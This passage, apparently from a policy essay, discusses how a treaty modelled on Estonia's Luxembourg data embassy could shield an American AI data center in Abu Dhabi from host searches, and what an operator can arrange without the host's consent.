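A treaty could also protect the inner perimeter. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where local officials may not enter the server space without Estonia's consent. A similar clause in Abu Dhabi would give American guards a legal reason to refuse a police search, something no contract with Khazna could provide. But Estonia's agreement protects a government's own data, and the UAE might be reluctant to give a private company the same status. Brookings also points out that an agreement with the host cannot guarantee a site's physical safety.

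The operator can arrange spare capacity and keep its best models in the United States without the host's permission. American guards, sealed deliveries and treaty protection all need the host's agreement, which is easiest to get before a company signs a lease. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommend involving security staff at that stage and having them consider jurisdiction, among other factors. If the UAE disperses the rest of the campus, the American companies will have another chance to negotiate these terms for each site.
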